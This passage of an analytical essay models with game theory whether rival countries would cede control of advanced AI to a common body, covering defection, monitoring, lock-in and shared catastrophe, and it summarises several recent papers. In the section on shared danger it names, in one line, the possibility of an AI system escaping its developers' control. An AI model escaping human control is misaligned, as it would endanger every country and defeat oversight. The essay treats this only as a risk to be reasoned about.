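The example also assumes that the country has no other income, so losing leaves it with nothing. If each country already has 1,000 from the rest of its economy, the even chance of another 100 is worth about 49.4 to it under square-root utility, compared with a certain 50. It would then accept a governance loss of only around 1 percent in exchange for insurance. With an existing income of 100, the figure is about 9 percent. Insurance is therefore a strong motive for supranational control only when the technology would be worth much more than the existing economy.

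Countries have more reason to accept supranational control if the loser would also lose some of what it already had. Suppose each country has an economy of 1,000, and the winner would gain a prize of 100 and ruin half of the loser's economy. Each country then has an even chance of ending up with 1,100 or 500, an average of 800. It would do better to join a common body even if that body wasted the entire prize, because it would keep its 1,000. Most of this gain doesn't depend on countries' attitudes to risk, because the gamble leaves them worse off on average.

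Sharing the prize works as insurance only while the winner is unknown. A country that is sure of winning has no reason to give up half of its prize, which is why the pledges that Bova and colleagues study come before the windfall. This motive does not strictly require a common body, because two countries could keep their own programmes and promise that the winner would pay the loser half. They would need a common owner only if neither expected the other to pay. If countries would settle anyway and divide the prize in proportion to their arms, each already has a certain share, so there is little left to insure.

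### Could the common body cost more than the rivalry?

The main objection to supranational control is that a common body may lose more of the technology's value than rivalry would. For example, two countries whose rivalry would use up 25 of the 100 should refuse to join a body that would lose 30. But the models treat g as known, and no common body has yet run a technology of this value, so any estimate of g has to come from reasoning about where the losses would arise.

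Some costs of supranational control, such as those of a treaty, a secretariat, inspectors and secure buildings, are about the same however much the technology is worth. If these total 30 and the body loses nothing else, two countries sharing a prize of 100 get 35 each, compared with the 25 each would net from a contest. With a prize of 40, they would get 5 each from the body and 10 each from a contest. The two arrangements give equal payoffs at a prize of 60. Because spending on a contest grows with the prize while these costs stay fixed, a very valuable technology is a better candidate for joint control than a modest one.

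The same cost is easier to justify if the body settles more than one dispute. For two separate prizes of 40, a body costing 30 leaves each country with 25, compared with 20 from two contests. This is one way to understand Kim and Wolford's finding that external enforcement prevails when countries interact often and the cost of integration is low. They also find that external enforcement does better when violations are difficult to predict. Rivals in AI would plausibly interact often, since they would be dealing with each other over chips, models and military uses for years, but integration between the United States and China would be costly.

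Inspection may account for a large part of the governance loss, g. Gan's test for a pause has the same form as the governance-loss condition. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. In Gan's numerical example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out a pause from the start. A common owner might need less inspection, as Barnard and colleagues argued about uranium mines. Gan also cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan's monitoring cost counts only resources, but g should also include this security risk.

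Delay also reduces what members gain. If the technology's value to them falls by 5 percent for each year they wait, a body that takes two years longer than a national programme loses about 10 percent of the prize. If the value halves every year, a one-year delay loses 50 percent, enough to cancel the advantage over a two-country contest. Which rate is more realistic depends partly on which countries are outside the body. A lead in AI loses value quickly because others catch up. If every country capable of catching up is a member, delay mostly means waiting longer for the benefits.

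Members may also want different things from the technology, so a body that must satisfy two governments might choose uses that neither would have put first. If each values the compromise at 80 percent of its own first choice, g is 0.2 even if the administration is flawless. The body's officials, or one dominant member, might also take control of the body. If that would leave the other members with nothing, a 10 percent chance of it reduces what they can expect to receive by 10 percent.

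Another objection is that rivalry wastes less than the contest formula implies. In that formula all spending is waste, but in a technology race a lot of the money goes into research and data centres, which have other uses. Suppose that half of the 50 that two countries spend is useful and eventually repays its cost to both of them equally. If their spending stays the same, each nets 37.5 from national control, and the break-even loss is 25 percent instead of 50. Competition might also produce a better technology than a single organisation would, which would lower the break-even loss further. This seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that the simple contest describes AI, where the companies' spending on computing creates the prize.

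Together, these losses can easily become substantial. If a body loses 10 percent to administration and inspection, another 10 percent to delay and 20 percent to compromise, it keeps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 of the prize, or about 65 out of 100. Each of two members then gets 32.4. That is more than the 25 each would net from a contest with r = 1, but less than the 37.5 from one with r = 0.5 or the 40 each would keep if both could limit their arms spending to 10.

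## Will countries keep to supranational control if any of them can defect?

Suppose first that defection is impossible. Two identical countries, A and B, can sign a treaty that permanently hands the technology to a common body. The treaty takes effect only if both sign. The body wastes 10 percent of the prize of 100, so each country gets 45. If either refuses to sign, both keep national control and each nets 25 from the contest. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

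| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 45, 45 | 25, 25 |
| **A refuses** | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |

If B signs, A gets 45 by signing and 25 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 25 either way. Signing is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. But joint refusal is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither country can change the result by signing alone.

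This bad equilibrium is fragile. If signing lowers A's payoff by 1 because of trouble at home, and success raises it by 20, A should sign as long as it sees more than a 5 percent chance that B will too. The countries can also sign one after the other. Once A has signed, B gains 20 by following, and A can foresee this. So two countries that could bind themselves should have little difficulty forming a pool.

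No court or police force has authority over the countries. Technical devices such as the shared switches in Forethought's plan could make a seizure harder, but the country where the data centres are might still take the buildings and the chips.

### A pool that members can rob

Without the binding force, the payoffs are T = 100 for a country that seizes the technology from a loyal partner, R = 45 for each loyal member, P = 25 for each side in an open contest, and S = 0 for the country that loses the technology. The seizer in the first example spent 10 and kept 90, but here it keeps the full 100 because, under the contest formula, any spending beats a rival that spends nothing. A real seizure would cost something, so it would be less tempting than it is with these payoffs.

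This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gains 55 by seizing if B is loyal, and 25 by fighting if B is not. If the countries play only once and nothing else restrains them, both seek national control, and each loses the 20 it would have gained from the common body.

### How patient do countries have to be?

Countries usually deal with each other for many years, so they can punish a defector later. Suppose the technology yields 100 in every period, and both countries follow a *grim trigger*: they stay loyal until one of them attempts a seizure, and then fight for national control forever. Each values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today, where δ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1.

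Staying loyal is worth

45 + 45δ + 45δ² + … = 45/(1 − δ)

and seizing the technology is worth

100 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 100 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that loyalty pays if 45 is at least 100(1 − δ) + 25δ, which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 55/75 ≈ 0.73

With a discount factor of 0.9, loyalty is worth 450 and seizure 325. With a discount factor of 0.5, loyalty is worth 90 and seizure 125.

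δ depends on both how much a government values future income and how likely the arrangement is to last. If a period is a year, impatience alone would put few governments below 0.73, since few value next year's income at only three quarters of this year's. But a government that would otherwise use 0.95, and sees a 25 percent chance each year that the technology will become worthless, has an effective discount factor of 0.71 and would defect.

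A period is the time the other countries take to notice a seizure and respond, which need not be a year. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) builds this delay into a model of two states. In that model, an agreement holds only if the discount rate multiplied by the delay is no more than ln((T − P)/(T − R)), which is 0.31 with the payoffs here. Countries that discount the future by 5 percent a year could therefore tolerate a delay of about six years, and countries that discount it by 20 percent only about a year and a half.

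Cooperation in a larger pool generally requires more patient members. For n countries and a costless common body, T is V, R is V/n and P is V/n², so the threshold simplifies to n/(n + 1). A country that seizes control gains n times as much at once as it loses in each later period. If V is 100, it gains 50 at once and loses 25 per later period in a two-member pool, compared with a gain of 90 and a loss of 9 per period in a ten-member pool.

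| Members | Discount factor needed, g = 0 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

A wasteful body is also harder to sustain, because members lose less if it collapses. With g at 0.3, two members need slightly more patience than three, since each of the two gets only 35 from the body, not much more than the 25 from a contest. At the break-even governance loss, the threshold reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

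Caro-Burnett and colleagues get the same minimum discount factor, two thirds, for two countries that share a resource without arming, if war does no damage. If fighting would destroy 40 percent of the resource, the minimum falls to 0.22, because the victim responds to an attack at once and the attacker wins a smaller prize.

Countries that are too impatient for complete disarmament can do much better than the full contest. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no war damage, the formula of Caro-Burnett and colleagues gives arms of 2.8 each instead of 25, which leaves each country with 47.2. The small stock of arms helps because attacking a rival that has some defences takes more than minimal resources. Similarly, a common body might be more stable if it or its members kept a modest force to guard the technology.

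### A long future can also delay agreement

Patience helps cooperation in the models so far, but Fearon argues that it can also make an agreement harder to reach, because countries have to choose the terms before they can enforce them. In the first phase of his model, the states favour different deals, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, which game theorists call a *war of attrition*. In the second phase, they enforce the chosen deal with a grim trigger.

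If the common body's 90 can be split only 50–40 or 40–50, the better share is worth an extra 10 a year for as long as the agreement lasts. A country that holds out gets 15 a year less than if it accepted the worse share, because it nets only 25 from the contest in the meantime. If neither country gives in at the start, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of 1/(3r), where r is the yearly discount rate. The delay is 1.7 years at 20 percent and 6.7 years at 5 percent. Patient countries hold out longer because the better share is worth more to them and a year's delay hurts them less. In the slowest equilibrium, holding out gains them nothing on average, since each could do just as well by conceding on the first day.

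An uneven split is also harder to enforce. The country that gets 40 needs a discount factor of at least 0.8 to stay loyal.

Fearon applies the argument to the early Cold War arms competition as well as to trade. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they expected any deal to last, so its terms were worth fighting over. But the cases don't isolate the effect of patience, and Fearon acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations.

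The result depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. In standard models where countries can propose any split and know each other's position, they agree immediately. Agreement can still be delayed if each is unsure how little the other would accept. An equal split is an obvious compromise for identical countries and should shorten the argument over money, but they would still have to agree on where to put the data centres and who should run the body.

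Fearon also points out that the historical evidence is biased, because countries that expect any agreement to collapse have little reason to negotiate seriously. Fear of cheating may therefore have prevented many talks from starting, while in the talks that do take place, the terms look like the main obstacle and cheating looks like a minor one. A good record of compliance with past treaties is thus weak evidence that countries would keep to a treaty when they could gain much more by cheating.

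### Lock-in

A grim trigger deters seizure only if the other countries can punish the seizer afterwards. Under *lock-in*, whoever first gains sole control keeps it permanently. An AI system might cause lock-in if it let its owner disable every rival's weapons and data centres.

The seizer then gets 100 in every period, which is worth 100/(1 − δ), while loyalty is still worth 45/(1 − δ). Greater patience raises both amounts in the same proportion, so seizure is better for every value of δ.

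There are cases in between. Let d be the chance in each later period that the others dislodge the seizer, after which everyone returns to the contest. The same kind of calculation shows that loyalty pays if

d ≥ 2.75(1 − δ)/δ

With a discount factor of 0.95, the seizer must face at least a 14 percent chance (d) of losing control each period to be deterred. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 3 percent chance is enough, so even a small chance of eventual punishment deters very patient countries. If d is zero, nothing that happens after the seizure can deter it.

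Caro-Burnett and colleagues study a richer version of this problem in a model of arming and settlement. The chance to eliminate a rival arises only at random times, and both countries can recognise it before they arm. The winner of a fight can then pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser and keep the whole resource from then on. The model assumes that the countries always find the best arrangement they could sustain, so any war results from their incentives and not from a misunderstanding.

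When elimination is permanent, extremely patient countries cooperate only until they get a chance to eliminate a rival, and then arm heavily and fight. The more patient they are, the higher the cost of elimination must be to prevent this. For a resource worth 100 a period, with no war damage and a discount factor of 0.9, a country under the model's conditions will leave a disarmed rival alone only if eliminating it would cost at least 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost must be at least 5,000.

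The prospect of this war can also make the earlier peace more expensive, because countries that need arms to keep the peace need more of them when an opportunity for elimination is more likely. They may even choose not to prevent the war when they could, because deterring each other indefinitely would take too many arms.

These results change if an eliminated country can recover. Very patient countries can then again sustain a fully disarmed peace, because the victor will eventually face a hostile rival. Caro-Burnett and colleagues cite Iraq, which spent a decade rebuilding its forces after the 1991 Gulf War. Whether patience would protect a pool for AI therefore depends on how long the advantage from seizing it would last. The threat of later punishment would work if other countries could soon build an equally good model, but not if the stolen model let its owner stop them.

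The model may still be too optimistic about settlements because it assumes that countries fully enforce any they reach. It therefore leaves out surprise attacks after a settlement, which members of a common body would worry about most.

### Keeping the other side able to retaliate

A country might also escape punishment for defecting because its partners can no longer compete. This could happen if the members of a common body closed their own programmes and one member kept most of the engineers.

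*The IAEA Solution* models a pact meant to keep two states, a leader and a laggard, from defecting. Research takes place over many periods, and its results are uncertain. Some discoveries cause accidents that hurt both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, the next one brings transformative AI, which ends the race and leaves the loser worse off. Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to whatever race they would have run without it.

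Paying the laggard often can't replace sharing knowledge with it. If the leader only paid, the gap would grow until the laggard had no hope of catching up, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing shortly before that point. The leader would foresee that and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats back to the start, so the two would never make the deal. Sharing knowledge can keep the gap constant, which preserves the laggard's threat to race.

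The size of the gap also matters. In one numerical example in the paper, the pact works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather race. If it is three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to keep sharing. Higher stakes can help in such cases, because they make the leader more anxious to avoid a race. If losing is less harmful in the same example, the pact doesn't work at any gap.

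The pact can survive some cheating. In one extension of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and in another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. In both, cooperation is still possible for some parameter values, for instance when transformative AI is probably a long way off.

However, this solution doesn't remove lock-in, because the leader keeps the final discovery and everything that follows from it. The laggard agrees because years of free technology are worth more to it than a small chance of winning. Two identical countries would have no reason to accept such an unequal outcome. They could still adopt the sharing of knowledge, by giving every member enough of the common body's technical know-how to restart its own programme.

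That know-how would also make it easier to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar trade-off in agreements between two AI powers. If an agreement relies on verification, either side can leave suddenly, but the other can respond just as suddenly once it notices. The paper suggests comparing agreements by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race. By that standard, letting every member keep the means to restart is safe as long as the others would notice a defection quickly.

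### Catching a seizure in time

Detection can deter a seizure even if the countries play only once. Let p be the chance that B discovers A's attempt before it succeeds. B then fights, and the attempt turns into an open contest worth 25 to each. A expects 25p + 100(1 − p) from the attempt and 45 from loyalty, so loyalty pays if

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 55/75 ≈ 0.73

This threshold is the same as the one for patience because, in both cases, A compares 45 with a weighted average of 100 and 25. The weight on 25 is the importance of the future in the repeated game and the chance of getting caught in the single game.

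Unlike patience, detection works even under lock-in, because it stops the seizer before its control is secure. Without lock-in, more of one can make up for less of the other. Countries then do at least as well by staying loyal if (1 − δ)(1 − p) is no more than 20/75, or about 0.27, where δ is the discount factor and p is the chance of detection. Countries with a discount factor of only 0.5 would need a 47 percent chance of detection instead of 73 percent.

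Meeting the threshold deters a country only if that country calculates correctly. At a detection rate of 73 percent, a reckless government that tried to defect anyway would still have a 27 percent chance of success. Under lock-in, one success is enough, so members might want a much higher detection rate than the formula requires.

The other countries must also be willing to fight when they detect an attempt to seize the technology. In this game they are, because fighting gives them 25 and giving way gives them nothing. If war were so destructive that P, the payoff from fighting, fell below zero, as in Chicken, a country attempting a seizure might expect the others to back down, and detecting the attempt would achieve little.

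Secrecy about unfinished technology makes it harder to detect defection in time. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each hide new capabilities until deployment. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the firms to keep restraining themselves. This suggests that a common body should monitor research and training as well as finished systems.

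### Why monitoring may have to increase

Gan calculates how much monitoring is needed to reach a given chance of detection when either the leader or the follower might secretly break a pause in AI development. In Gan's example, T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6, so the required chance of detection, (T − R)/(T − P), is 32 percent. This is much lower than 73 percent because a secret advance in this example costs money and raises the risk of a catastrophe, which makes it less tempting.

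If inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to react. A 32 percent chance of detection in that time requires a rate of about 0.032 a month, or one finding every 31 months on average. With the payoffs of 100, 45, 25 and 0, the required rate would be about one finding every nine months.

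The required rate rises during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of the pause and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

In Gan's example, the most that countries will pay for monitoring is enough only while the response window is at least 6.9 months, and the window falls below that after month 18.9. Other assumptions move this date considerably:

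| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A response takes one month to carry out | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Safety research makes cooperation more valuable, so countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspectors.

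The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. The more useful result is that a level of inspection that is adequate when countries sign may later become inadequate, even if no country breaks the rules. Repeated renewals, which the model leaves out, could make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder. Even before the final date, a race remains a second equilibrium, so adequate monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

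When countries have equal capabilities, one that cheats has no gap to close and moves ahead immediately. Cooperation then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but if six months is enough, it can't begin at the assumed cost of monitoring.

Supranational control could avoid part of this problem, depending on what the common body owns. If it owned only the AI models, its members' stocks of chips would keep growing, and each member could build a rival model faster every year. If it also owned the most powerful chips, a defector would first have to seize them or build replacements, which would take longer and be easier to notice. But the body would then control much of the computing power that its members use for ordinary business, which would probably raise the governance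 loss.

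## How does a danger shared by all countries change the game?

In the models so far, the worst outcome for a country has been losing the technology to a rival. Some technologies could also go wrong in a way that harms everyone, including whoever controls them. For example, an advanced AI system might escape its developers' control. A *shared danger* is a risk of catastrophe that one country's conduct creates for all countries. It makes seizing the technology less attractive, because a catastrophe would also harm the country that seized it.

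Suppose that national pursuit of the technology, by one country or by both, ends in catastrophe with probability h. The catastrophe destroys the prize of 100 and costs each country a further 100. Assume for now that the common body runs the technology safely. As before, the numbers are illustrations from standard contest theory. The payoffs become

R = 45

T = 100(1 − h) − 100h = 100 − 200h

P = 25(1 − h) − 100h = 25 − 125h

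S = −100h

S is now below zero. A country that stays loyal while its partner seizes the technology loses its share and still faces the danger.

| Danger h | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45 | 25 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.2 | 60 | 45 | 0 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.3 | 40 | 45 | −12.5 | −30 | Assurance game | 78% |
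| 0.4 | 20 | 45 | −25 | −40 | Assurance game | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 45 | −37.5 | −50 | Assurance game | 22% |

The game changes when h rises above 0.275, because T then falls below R. A country that trusts its partner to cooperate now prefers its 45 from the common body to the gamble of taking everything.

A still has to trust B to join. If h = 0.3 and A believes B will join with probability q, A expects 45q − 30(1 − q) from joining and 40q − 12.5(1 − q) from national control. These are equal at q = 17.5/22.5, so A should join only if it is at least 78 percent sure that B will. The required confidence is close to 100 percent when h is just above the switching point and falls quickly as h rises.

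Joint national control remains an equilibrium at every level of danger short of certainty. If B will pursue the technology anyway, A can't escape the danger by staying out, and competing gives A a chance of the prize.

When h is between 0.2 and 0.275, both countries pursue the technology even though each expects to lose by it, and both would be better off if nobody had invented it. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a similar puzzle as a game of preemption. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe.

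A danger too small to change the type of game still makes an agreement easier to enforce. At h = 0.2, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a seizure, compared with 73 percent when there is no danger.

The switching point depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. If each country would lose L on top of the prize, the switch comes at h = 55/(100 + L). That is 55 percent if L is zero and only 5.5 percent if L is 900. In Gan's model of a pause, a catastrophe takes away only what a country would otherwise have had. This helps explain why the model is a prisoner's dilemma even though, in its main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent when both countries advance.

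The common body may also cause the catastrophe. If it does so with probability h₀, R falls to 45 − 145h₀, and loyalty becomes the best reply to loyalty only when h, the danger from national pursuit, reaches 0.275 + 0.725h₀. With h₀ at 10 percent, that threshold is about 35 percent.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

Two national programmes may be more dangerous than one, because each takes less care over safety to stay ahead of the other. Let h₁ be the chance of catastrophe if one country pursues the technology alone and h₂ the chance if both do. T and S depend on h₁, and P depends on h₂.

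| Danger with one country | Danger with two | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80, 45, 0, −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 80, 45, −25, −10 | Chicken |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 40, 45, −12.5, −30 | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 40, 45, −37.5, −30 | Harmony |

A country stays loyal to a loyal partner if h₁ is above 0.275. It stays out of the race when its rival races if h₂ is above 0.2 + 0.8h₁, because entering would add more danger than the chance of the prize is worth. When both conditions hold, as in the last row, supranational control is each country's best choice whatever the other does.

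In the Chicken row, the danger deters a second country from racing, but not the first. One country takes the technology, with an expected payoff of 80, and the other lets it, with an expected payoff of −10. In the mixed equilibrium, where both choose at random, each goes for national control 70 percent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 24 percent.

Shared danger can therefore protect a seizer from retaliation, as Gan finds in the pause model. A leader that discovers the follower's secret advance will restart its own programme only if the position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and risk. This condition holds in Gan's main example, but that example assumes lower catastrophe risks than the scenario it is based on, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting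 than respond, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. In Gan's calculation, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less, and at the same monitoring cost cooperation is possible for only 0.1 months. Greater danger increases what countries gain from an agreement but can also make them unwilling to punish a violation, so it doesn't always make the agreement easier to keep.

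### Acceleration and sabotage

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. One country will develop AGI first and get A, and the other gets B, which is smaller. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger.

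Accelerating against a slower rival is worth an extra

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If k is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If k is smaller than c, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, then k is 20. When c is 10, joint restraint is worth 60 to each country but accelerating alone is worth 70, so both accelerate and each gets 50. When c is 30, accelerating alone is worth 50, so joint restraint becomes stable.

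With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it believes the probability that the other will do so is at least k/c, which is two thirds in the second example. This threshold halves if the danger doubles.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With probability p it doesn't arrive in a given round, and both collect some return from their progress so far. If C is the return to each when both hold back and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone, holding back is stable when

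(k − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F

With k = 20 and c = 10, C has to exceed F by about 1.1 if the chance of AGI each round is 10 percent, and by 10 if the chance is 50 percent. So cooperation is harder when countries think AGI is near, unless the danger is already greater than the advantage from speed.

The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. That assumption rules out Chicken and harmony, since a country whose rival has accelerated can't reduce the danger by slowing down. Abraham and colleagues say that future work could change this assumption, and could also consider cases where arriving second is better than arriving first.

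Root's paper, also from RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play usually helps cooperation. One possible reason it doesn't here is that a wonder weapon or a successful first strike could end the game before anyone can punish the country that used it.

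Conditions for cooperation appear only in the last version, which adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. By cooperation, Root means nonproliferation. This falls short of joint ownership, because two countries could agree to keep a technology away from others while each kept its own programme.

The threat of sabotage can also hold an agreement together. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals in which the United States and China would restrain themselves because each could destroy the other's data centres. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A credible threat of sabotage lowers T, but if sabotage could start a war, it also adds to the shared danger.

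### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

In the early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams choose a level of safety, and the risk of disaster depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other and what they know about each other's progress. A safe victory is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth something in between, falling to 0 only when hostility is at its maximum.

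In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be worse than getting nothing. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, compete to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses, which makes its programme completely safe, or races, which speeds the programme up but leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, σ. When σ is small, even a slight lead in capability decides the race.

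There are four possible results, which the paper calls strategic worlds:

- In **Safe Harmony**, both states pause whatever the other does.
- In **Trust**, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- In **Preemption**, the only stable outcome is a race.
- In **Subversion**, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it.

According to Roussel and colleagues, Safe Harmony and Preemption match the findings of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Trust and Subversion appear because a catastrophe can be worse than getting nothing and because states choose between two policies instead of adjusting safety by degrees.

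For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix simplify to two thresholds. A state pauses if its rival pauses when

C ≥ (W/2r)(1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1

and it pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/2r)(e^(r/σ) − 1) − 1

where r is the 15 percent risk. The table applies them to the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues use.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Race if C is below | Pause whatever the rival does if C is above |
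|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the result depends on trust. In the first row, the states race unless they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty makes a pause easier.

Subversion requires a clear gap in capability. For example, if W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both states choose the same policy, the formulas predict Subversion for C between about 1.4 and 3.6.

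Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. These answers are compatible with many other figures, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. If the risk were 5 percent, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

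### Why sharing the danger isn't enough to slow a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how careful rivals would be if they all faced the same catastrophe. The players are AI laboratories, not countries, and each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

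The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement for three laboratories | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each races for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Each decides alone, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
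| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

The first and last rows differ for two reasons. Each laboratory considers the harm that its speed does to itself but not to the others. Each also wants to take the prize from its rivals, although the group gains nothing from this because one of them will win it anyway.

Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of extra risk. The contest's share depends on which force is removed first, because the two reinforce each other. If laboratories first took account of all the harm their research causes but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 percent, and the contest would explain only about 39 percent of the extra risk. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent.

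Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories race at that speed. The model shows which motives would be needed to explain such a race, but it can't show that real laboratories behave this way. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

In Gan's model, safety rules that don't limit speed lose some of their effect because laboratories respond to the reduced danger by racing faster. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 54 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

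Gan's closest equivalent to joint ownership is an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its findings about capability at once. They then share one frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. Because each also faces all the extra danger that its own research creates, they slow down to the pace of the common rule.

A common body that ran the only project should have the same effect on its members, though Gan's caveats would also apply. If findings reached members after a delay, or if a member kept some research private, members would regain part of their reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the laboratories published.

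In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the players are also firms, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are, and at high risk only restraint is. Racing stops being an equilibrium at high risk because a firm that was ahead would rather wait, and it could do so without falling behind. Faster safety research favours restraint, but it doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

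### From restraint to joint ownership

All of these models are about restraint. None of them includes countries owning the technology together, so the results apply to joint ownership only with adjusted payoffs.

In some models, restraint means that nobody builds the technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives both sides zero if neither builds superintelligence. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

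W/(W + D)

The break-even probability of catastrophe is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

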